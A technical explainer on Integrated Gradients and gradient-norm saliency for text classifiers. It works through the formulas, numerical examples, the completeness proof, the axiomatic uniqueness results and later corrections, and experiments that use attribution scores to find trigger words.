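# Integrated Gradients for text classifiers: signed token scores, gradient norms and the selection of influential tokens

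## Text classifiers, gradients and the idea of attribution

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute an answer from a very large number of learned values, and nobody can read the reason for a particular answer off those values. Attribution methods address this for one prediction at a time by giving each token (a word or piece of a word) a number for its part in the prediction. Integrated Gradients is an attribution method whose scores are positive for tokens that raised the classifier's score for a class and negative for tokens that lowered it. A gradient norm is a simpler alternative that gives each token a number that is never negative.

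LIT, an open-source program for inspecting language models, illustrates the difference between gradient norms and signed scores. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, and it is now called the "Learning Interpretability Tool". A user enters a sentence, and the program colours the background of each token by its score. Hovering over a token shows the exact value, according to the tool's *UI Guide*. The tool's *Salience Maps for Text* describes two colour scales. Gradient norms run from 0 to 1 in shades of purple, with darker shades for larger values. Signed scores run from −1 to 1, with red for negative and green for positive. If the classifier has labelled a review "negative", a dark purple "tedious" means only that the output is sensitive to that word, while a green "tedious" means that the word pushed the output towards the label "negative".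 Green marks support for whichever class the user is asking about, even when that class is "negative".

The choice of attribution method can completely change how important a token appears. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which, for the same classifier, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from a gradient norm, a middling score from Integrated Gradients, and the lowest score from two other signed methods. A developer who suspects that the classifier has tied certain names to a label would not know whether this example supports the suspicion. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things.

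### From a review to a prediction

Before a classifier processes a review such as "a sometimes tedious film", an example from the LIT tutorial, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer word may be split into several tokens, each of which later receives its own score. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) used a limited vocabulary of 29,493 entries for film reviews and mapped every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training data to a single "unknown" entry.

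Neural networks work on continuous numbers, but text consists of discrete symbols, so the classifier uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. Training sets these numbers together with the rest of the network. The film-review classifier of Denil and colleagues had ten numbers per word; later models use far more. Embeddings also make gradients possible, because a vector can change by small amounts. It can move a hundredth of the way from "tedious" to "exciting", even though no English word lies there.

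The layers of the network then combine the vectors, so the effect of "tedious" may depend on a "not" or "sometimes" before it. The final layer outputs the logits, one raw score for each class, which can take any value. Suppose the review gets a logit of 2.0 for "negative" and −1.0 for "positive". To turn these into probabilities, the classifier raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or about 0.95, for "negative". The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

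An explanation accounts for the score of one class, called the target class. This is usually the predicted class, though a user may ask about another. The score can be either a logit or a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits when they generated images typical of a class, because the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. In the example, lowering the "positive" logit from −1.0 to −2.0 while leaving the "negative" logit unchanged raises the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.98. Bastings and colleagues report the opposing argument, that only probabilities reflect how a class stands relative to the others. Both choices are defensible, but they explain different quantities.

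### The gradient for one token

Let f be the logit of the target class and let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be the embedding of "tedious", with d entries. The derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the rate at which the logit changes when x₁ alone changes. If it equals 0.8, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.008; if it equals −0.8, the logit falls by the same amount. There is one such derivative for every entry, and the gradient is the list of them:

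∇f = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

The gradient of the logit with respect to one token is a vector that has the same number of components as the token's embedding. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all tokens in a single backward pass.

A word's gradient is a vector with one derivative for each entry in the word's embedding, so it cannot directly set the word's colour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, printed the absolute value of every derivative in a grid, with a row for each word and a cell for each of the 60 entries in its embedding. The four words of "I hate the movie" fill 240 cells. The row for "hate" stands out, but a user with a longer text wants one number per word. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, point out that most applications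 to language need a rule for combining the entries.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, gives two such rules. One takes the length (norm) of the gradient vector, which is never negative. The other, called gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. This sum can be negative, but the review takes its absolute value, as did Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. An unsigned score may therefore be the absolute value of a signed score rather than a gradient norm.

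### Sensitivity and contribution

People use "importance" for two properties of a token, sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the token's vector changed slightly. Contribution is how much the token raised or lowered a particular output.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish the output's sensitivity to a feature from that feature's contribution to the output. An investor's capital in ten years is 1.05 times the sum in investment A plus 10 times the sum in investment B. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in B adds almost ten times as much to the final capital as an extra dollar in A. But if the investor holds $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, A supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and B only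 $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call scores that measure sensitivity "local" and scores that measure contribution "global", although "global" still refers to a single input. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, use the same distinction and argue that researchers should compare local and global methods separately.

The same split applies to text. Suppose a very simple classifier uses embeddings with two entries, and its logit for "negative" is the sum, over all tokens, of the first entry minus twice the second. Invented embeddings for the review give the following results.

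| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.2, 0.1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0.0 |
| sometimes | (−0.3, 0.1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | −0.5 |
| tedious | (0.5, −1.0) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| film | (0.4, 0.2) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0.0 |

The gradient is the same for every token, so a gradient norm would highlight "a" and "tedious" in the same shade of purple. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change to either vector has the same effect. The products in the last column measure contribution. "Tedious" added 2.5 to the logit, "sometimes" subtracted 0.5, and the column adds up to the logit of 2.0. Real networks are not linear, and their gradients differ from token to token, which is why norms have some use in practice. But nonlinearity also causes the opposite problem, where a token contributes a lot but its gradient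 is close to zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This flattening is called saturation. Li and colleagues found a related problem with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In a simple recurrent network, which processes words one after another, the large derivatives were all in the second clause. Yet the network classified the full sentence as very negative, and the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. The opening words must have decided the result, despite their small derivatives. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes.

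Sensitivity is still the right quantity for someone who wants to know how to alter a text so that the prediction changes, and Ancona and colleagues list constructing adversarial inputs as a use for it. For explaining a prediction, they recommend contribution. That recommendation is based on what the two quantities mean, and only experiments can show which computed score better picks out the tokens a given network relies on.

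Measuring a word's contribution requires a comparison. If "tedious" added 2.5 to the logit, the logit would have been 2.5 lower with a vector of zeros in the word's place. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame a cause, they also implicitly compare with a situation in which the cause is absent. Their definition of an attribution includes this comparison. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that gives each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline, which is a reference input that represents absence.

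### Faithfulness and human judgement

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two, because an explanation can have either property without the other. A highlight on "tedious" looks right to anyone who knows English, even if the classifier relied on "film". They give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model.

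People therefore cannot measure faithfulness by looking at the highlights, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Highlights marked as correct by human annotators do not help either, since they record which words ought to decide the case, and a developer needs explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones. Even a demonstrated benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

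Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two most common tests for highlights. A tester deletes the highlighted tokens and checks whether the model's confidence drops, or keeps only those tokens and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A weakness of both tests is that the altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Among the kinds of highlight Sun compared, those that link whole phrases did best on most measures, but showed a trade-off between faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, and agreement with human annotations.

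Tenney and colleagues ran a small check of this sort. Their classifier labelled "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and the highlights suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. These edits confirm that the classifier used both words, but they concern only one sentence and do not establish that the scores of the remaining words are right.

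We should not expect any method to pass every such test, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must go wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Token scores also do not show the model's logic or the interactions between tokens, as Bastings and colleagues acknowledge.

### Origins of the methods

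Gradient saliency, which highlights the parts of an input with large gradients, came to text from images. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel and highlighted the largest absolute values, reasoning that these pixels need to change least to affect the score most. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, which they reduced to one number by keeping the largest. In 2014 Denil and colleagues applied the technique to film reviews to pick out sentences for a summary. Wider adoption for text followed in 2015 and 2016. Li and colleagues applied first-derivative saliency to sentiment classifiers, and *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) applied it to requests written by Wikipedia users, where "help" weighed more than "please". All of this work used absolute values, which discard the sign.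 Google still offers an unsigned score, the gradient norm, in LIT for models that generate text, as a measure of how much each earlier token influences the output. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input to get around saturation, and also produces signed scores.

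## How Integrated Gradients scores each token

Integrated Gradients compares the classifier's output on a text with its output on a baseline and divides the difference among the tokens. A token's score depends on how far its embedding is from the baseline embedding and on how strongly the output responds as the embedding moves from the baseline to its actual value.

### The calculation, step by step

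Let x be the list of all n × d numbers in the embeddings of a text with n tokens, where each token's embedding has d entries. Let x′ be the matching list for the baseline, and let f be the output to explain, either the logit or the probability of the target class.

1. Choose the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros for every entry; the embedding of a padding token or a mask token is a common alternative, and the choice affects the scores.
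2. Mark m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x. Point number k is x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). All tokens move together, so at the halfway point every embedding is halfway to its actual value.
3. Compute the gradient of f at each point, with one backward pass per point.
4. Average the m gradients, entry by entry.
5. Multiply each averaged derivative by the displacement xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is how far that entry moved.
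6. For each token, add up its d products. The total is the token's signed score.

With more and more points, the average in step 4 approaches an integral. The exact attribution for entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text, and the derivative is taken at the point in brackets. A computer replaces the integral with a finite sum, known as a Riemann sum:

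IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

Steps 5 and 6 together compute the dot product of the displacement of the token's embedding and the average gradient for that token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) writes the method in this form, for a logit and with the mask token as the baseline. If the baseline is zeros, the displacement is the embedding itself, so Integrated Gradients differs from gradient times input only in using the average gradient along the line instead of the gradient at the text.

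The difference matters when the output saturates. In the 2017 paper's example, the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the displacement of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

### A three-word example

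In a simple example, a classifier has a single logit for "positive", which is the dot product of w = (2, −1) and the sum of all the token embeddings. The text has three tokens, "great", "plot" and "dull", and the baseline is all zeros. The gradient for every token is (2, −1) at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, so the average gradient is also (2, −1) for any number of steps.

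| Token | Embedding | Product for first entry | Product for second entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.5, 0) | 3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| plot | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| dull | (−1, 0.5) | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The logit is 0 on the baseline and 0.6 on the text, and the scores add up to this difference. "Great" raises the logit by 3 and "dull" lowers it by 2.5. The second entry of "dull" is positive, but its product is negative because the derivative there is negative. The sign of a score therefore depends on both the displacement and the gradient.

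Now suppose the user wants to explain the probability. With a single logit z, the classifier computes it with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 on the baseline and 0.646 on the text. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient for each token is now p(1 − p) × (2, −1), and it changes along the line. Four steps give these values:

| α | Logit | Probability p | p(1 − p) |
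|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.537 | 0.2486 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.2445 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.611 | 0.2378 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.2288 |

The average slope is 0.2399. Multiplying the three logit scores by it gives 0.720 for "great", 0.024 for "plot" and −0.600 for "dull", which add up to 0.144. The true difference in probability is 0.146. The sum is smaller because the slope decreases along the line and each step uses the slope at its far end.

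In this case, dividing the rise in probability by the rise in the logit gives the exact average without any steps, which is 0.1457/0.6 = 0.2428. The resulting scores are about +0.728, +0.024 and −0.607, and they sum to 0.1457 before rounding.

When the output is a probability, a token's score depends on the other tokens in the text, even in a classifier as simple as this one. A text consisting only of "great" has a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953, so "great" by itself adds 0.453 to the baseline. Its score rises to 0.728 in the three-word text because "dull" keeps the logit close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

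### Why the scores add up

Completeness holds for any classifier with a sufficiently well-behaved output, and the proof is short. Define a function of one variable that follows the output along the line:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′))

It starts at g(0) = f(x′) and ends at g(1) = f(x). As α increases, every entry xᵢ moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

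The fundamental theorem of calculus states that integrating the slope of g from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). On the right-hand side, the displacements are constants and come out of the integral, which leaves the sum of the attributions IGᵢ. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This sum has n × d terms, one for each embedding entry. Adding the d terms of each token first and then adding the n totals gives the same result, so the token scores are complete too. Most other ways of reducing the terms to one number per token lose this property. In the three-word example, the lengths of the pairs of products are 3.0, 0.22 and 2.06. They add up to 5.29, but the logit changed by only 0.6.

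A second advantage of summing is that the score stays the same when the embedding coordinates rotate, because the sum is a dot product. The individual entries of an embedding depend on the coordinate system that training happened to produce. The disadvantage of summing is that opposite effects within one token cancel, as they partly do for "plot". A token whose entries contributed +5 and −5 would get a score of 0.

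Summing each token's attributions over its embedding entries is also the usual practice. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* applies the method to a sentiment classifier with 256 token positions per text and 768 entries per embedding, so one sentence produces 196,608 attributions, which summing reduces to 256. The classifier labelled "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative. For that class, "dislike" got a positive score and "love" a negative one. The tokenizer's start and end markers scored exactly zero because Seldon kept them in the baseline, so their displacement was zero.

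*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same sum to an inner layer of a language model. The baseline is the layer's state without the prompt, and the total is the effect of inserting the prompt. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) also sums over the entries, but then takes absolute values to measure the strength of a token's influence regardless of direction. The resulting scores no longer add up to the change in output.

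The condition that the output f be well behaved must allow for functions with corners, where no derivative exists, because many networks use them. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that f be continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of the actual rise of 1.

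Their corrected proof assumes that the output changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input (the Lipschitz condition), and that the output has a derivative at almost every point on the line itself. Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. For example, the function max(x, y) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x and y are equal there. Such exact ties should be rare in a trained text classifier.

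A user can check completeness by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the difference in output. The attribution library Captum reports the gap automatically. In its tutorial on film reviews, which uses 500 steps, the gaps for six short reviews were between 0.00005 and 0.0007. The tutorial then divides each review's scores by the norm of its score vector before colouring the words. This preserves the signs and proportions, but the displayed scores no longer add up to the difference in output. A small gap shows only that the arithmetic is accurate, because a poorly chosen baseline can produce one just as easily.

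Because of completeness, the scores are in the same units as the model's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that a score's size is how much of the change in the output it accounts for, and its sign is the direction of that change. In the probability example, the scores account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.646, not the whole 0.646. If the baseline output is close to zero, the scores can be read as shares of the output itself, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues recommend such a baseline.

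### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them. They did not develop the method by comparing scores with experimental results because, they argued, nobody can tell whether the attribution method, the model or the altered test data caused a bad test result.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
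|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the text and the baseline differ in one input and the outputs differ, that input has a non-zero score. | Using only the gradient at the text, which may be zero where the output has flattened |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores. | Scores that depend on how someone built the network |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. | Gradient norms, among others, because lengths do not add up in this way |
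| Dummy | An input that never affects the output has a score of zero. | Credit for tokens that the network ignores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output on the text minus the output on the baseline. | Scores on an arbitrary scale, or scores that leave part of the change unexplained |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values in the text, and equal values in the baseline, have equal scores. | Favouring one of two inputs that play the same role |

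DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two of the main competitors in 2017, do not satisfy implementation invariance. Both pass the output score back through the network, dividing it up at each layer. To avoid flat regions, they replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so the route through the intermediate layers does not affect the result, but these ratios do not obey it in general. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example of two small networks that compute the same function but to which each method gives different scores.

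For Integrated Gradients, sensitivity follows from completeness. An input with the same value in the text and the baseline has zero displacement, so its score is zero. If only one input differs, its score must therefore equal the whole change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add that this argument does not work for attribution methods in general, since a method could satisfy completeness while assigning the change to the wrong input.

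Implementation invariance guarantees identical scores only for networks whose outputs match on every possible input vector, including the many vectors that correspond to no word. Two classifiers could give identical outputs for every possible text and still differ at points between the embeddings. The line from the baseline passes through such points, so the classifiers' token scores could also differ.

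### The uniqueness claims and their repair

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the text, but integrating the gradient along a curve between them also gives attributions that add up to the change in output. Methods of this kind are called path methods. Lerma and Lucas show how the choice of path affects the scores, using the product x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the curve within the unit square, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two scores always add up to 1, but they are equal only for some curves, including the straight line.

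Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight-line path with two claims. The first was that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that the straight-line method is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both.

The first claim came from economics, where researchers study how to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants. Integrated Gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule from 1974, the Aumann–Shapley method. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for a classifier, in which words can lower the output and scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim fails without these assumptions. Their counterexample again uses the product x₁x₂, with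 a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), and takes a detour:

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the product stays at 0, and neither input gets anything.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), the product rises to 1 while only x₁ moves, so x₁ gets +1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), the product falls back to 0 while only x₂ moves, so x₂ gets −1.

The scores are +1 and −1. They add up to the total change, which is zero, and the method satisfies all four axioms. Yet x₂ has the same value in the input as in the baseline, and the straight-line path gives both variables a score of 0. The 2017 claim concerned only monotone paths, on which no variable's value reverses direction. For this function, no monotone path or average of monotone paths can produce a negative score.

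Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input has a negative score if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original four axioms also allow methods that do not use paths.

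The second claim fails because a path can satisfy symmetry without being the straight line. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values in the text and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They called their construction artificial and saw no reason to prefer it in practice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the original theorem as an established result.

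Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then gave four sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients.

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods using one monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
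| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing units does not change the scores. If a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and someone converts both the model and the data to Celsius, the temperature should keep its score. This property requires the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline, which rules out Lerma and Lucas's construction.

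The proportionality axiom applies to functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs, with a baseline of zero. It requires each input's score to be proportional to the input's value, as when investors share a return according to the money they put in. In the sigmoid example, the probability depends only on the sum of 3, 0.1 and −2.5, and the scores of 0.728, 0.024 and −0.607 are in the same ratio. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more natural for dividing money than for explaining a model.

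Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of displacement. If, everywhere between the baseline and the text, one model's output is at least as responsive to one input as a second model's output is to another input, then the first input's score per unit must be at least as large as the second's. This version of the axiom applies to smooth functions. For networks with ReLUs, the result requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a form of the axiom that does not rely on derivatives.

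The fourth set starts from simple functions and builds up to complicated ones by approximation. For example, the product of x₁¹⁰⁰ and x₂ rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹ as both inputs move from 0 to 2. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of this increase and x₂ 1/101, in proportion to their powers. The Shapley value, the best-known alternative, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order, so it gives each input half.

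The Shapley value also satisfies the six axioms in the table, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. They claimed uniqueness only among methods that use a single path. They compared the two methods on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is smaller along the whole line from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full change of 1. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, since neither has any effect until the other has switched from its baseline value. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They objected more strongly to the computation the Shapley value requires, because the number of orders in which the inputs can switch grows extremely fast with the number of inputs.

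Apollo Research's *Interpretability* adds a different axiom to argue for Integrated Gradients. If rotating the coordinates puts the whole input vector on one axis, that axis should receive all of the attribution. The proof sketch starts from the first 2017 claim in its original form, so it has the same gap and would also need non-decreasing positivity. In the comments below the post, one reader rejected completeness itself and doubted that any sensible method could provide it. The reply was that scores without a fixed total hardly count as attributions.

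The repaired theorems are sound, but they are persuasive only to someone who accepts the axioms, and some of the axioms are matters of taste. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think there is unlikely to be a single best method, and note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. The axioms constrain how a method divides the change in output, given a baseline, but none of them concerns faithfulness, so experiments are needed to establish whether the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the classifier relies on.

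### Trigger words in questions

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a text classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Question-answering programs often do this with handwritten rules, such as one that says a question starting with "when" asks for a date. The researchers wanted to find new rules by examining what a trained network had learned. They trained a convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words, on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. They then scored the words in each question for the predicted type, using a baseline of zeros.

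The scores largely agreed with the familiar rules. For example, "how many" had high scores when the network predicted a numeric answer. The scores also suggested a rule not on the usual list, that "total number" indicates a numeric answer. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", which the network correctly classified as a yes/no question, "charles" had a positive score. The network had apparently learned, mistakenly, to treat the name as a sign of a yes/no question, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data.

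Because the score is signed, it links the name to a particular answer type. The evidence is thin, however. The paper shows nine coloured questions and does not report how often "charles" had this effect, or what happened to the prediction when someone replaced the name. (Its colours also differ from LIT's: red marks positive scores and blue marks negative ones.)

In a follow-up study, *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) ran tests of this kind on other models, including a network that answers questions about images by choosing among 3,000 possible answers. Their baseline was an empty question with the same image. They left out cases where the network gave the same answer to the empty question as to the original, since the scores then have little change to explain.

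For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. "Symmetrical" had a low score and, consistent with this, replacing it with "spherical" did not change the answer. Across the dataset, the highest-scoring words were often generic, such as "what", "there" and "how".

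Mudrakarta and colleagues then used the scores to predict which phrases would mislead the network. They put meaningless openings made of high-scoring generic words, such as "in not a lot of words", in front of the questions. Accuracy fell from 61.1% on the original questions to 19% when a question counted as correct only if the network answered it correctly with each of three such openings. Three comparable openings made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", lowered accuracy only to 46.9%. This comparison is better evidence than the coloured examples, because the scores correctly predicted which openings would lower accuracy more.

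The network kept more than half of its original accuracy with every word except "color" deleted from the questions. Much of this result reflects how heavily the network relied on the image, since it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all.

Another test used a program that answers the questions in WikiTableQuestions by choosing operations to carry out on a table. Generic words such as "in" and "the" again influenced its choices more than nouns and adjectives did. Removing the generic words reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%, and adding meaningless phrases built from them reduced it to 3.3%.

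## What gradient norms measure and what they leave out

A token's Integrated Gradients score is a dot product of two vectors, while a gradient norm is the length of one vector. Lengths are never negative, so a gradient norm cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output. It also leaves out the token's embedding and uses the gradient only at the text itself.

### The L1 and L2 norms

Let g = (g₁, …, g_d) be the gradient of the output with respect to one token's embedding, at the actual text. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and its L2 norm is its ordinary length:

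‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

For the gradient (2, −1), the L1 norm is 3 and the L2 norm is √5, or about 2.24. Some researchers divide the L1 norm by the number of entries, which gives the mean absolute value. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses both this mean and the L2 norm. All embeddings in a model have the same number of entries, so the division does not change the ranking of the tokens.

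The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently. A token with gradient (3, 0) has L1 and L2 norms of 3, while a token with gradient (2, 2) has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 2.83, so the second token ranks higher under L1 and lower under L2. The L1 norm is relatively larger for gradients that spread over many entries. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, the choice of norm made little difference.

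### The largest change in any direction

Suppose the embedding moves by a small vector δ. To a first approximation, the output changes by the dot product

g · δ = ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the movement. The cosine is at most 1, so a movement of length ε can raise the output by at most ε‖g‖₂, and it does so when it points along the gradient. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, prove this for language models that generate text, and the argument is the same for classifiers. The L2 norm is therefore the largest first-order change in output per unit of movement. The L1 norm has a similar meaning under a different limit. If each entry may change by at most ε, the largest possible rise is ε‖g‖₁.

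With a gradient of (2, −1), moving 0.1 along the gradient raises the logit by about 0.22, and moving the same distance in the opposite direction lowers it by the same amount. The gradient's norm is 2.24 in both cases. If a two-class model's score for "negative" is minus its score for "positive", switching the class being explained changes the gradient to (−2, 1). Every signed score then changes sign, but the norms stay the same.

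Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, subtract the score of the runner-up class from the score of the predicted class and take the norm of the gradient of this difference. This norm measures how sensitive the choice between the two classes is to a token, but it does not show which class the token favours.

Moving an embedding in a typical direction can change the output much less than moving it in the worst direction. In an embedding with d entries, a movement in a random direction changes the output by about ‖g‖₂/√d per unit of length (as a root mean square), which is about 1/28 of the gradient norm for 768 entries. Changes from one word to another are not random, but there is no guarantee that any of them lies close to the worst direction.

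Adversarial training shifts the embeddings in the direction that most increases the model's error and trains the model to resist the shift. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the shifted embeddings typically no longer match any word in the vocabulary, which makes the shift hard to interpret. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) avoids this problem by allowing only combinations of directions from the current word to other existing words.

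The gradient can also estimate the effect of one particular replacement. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the new embedding and the old one:

change in output ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

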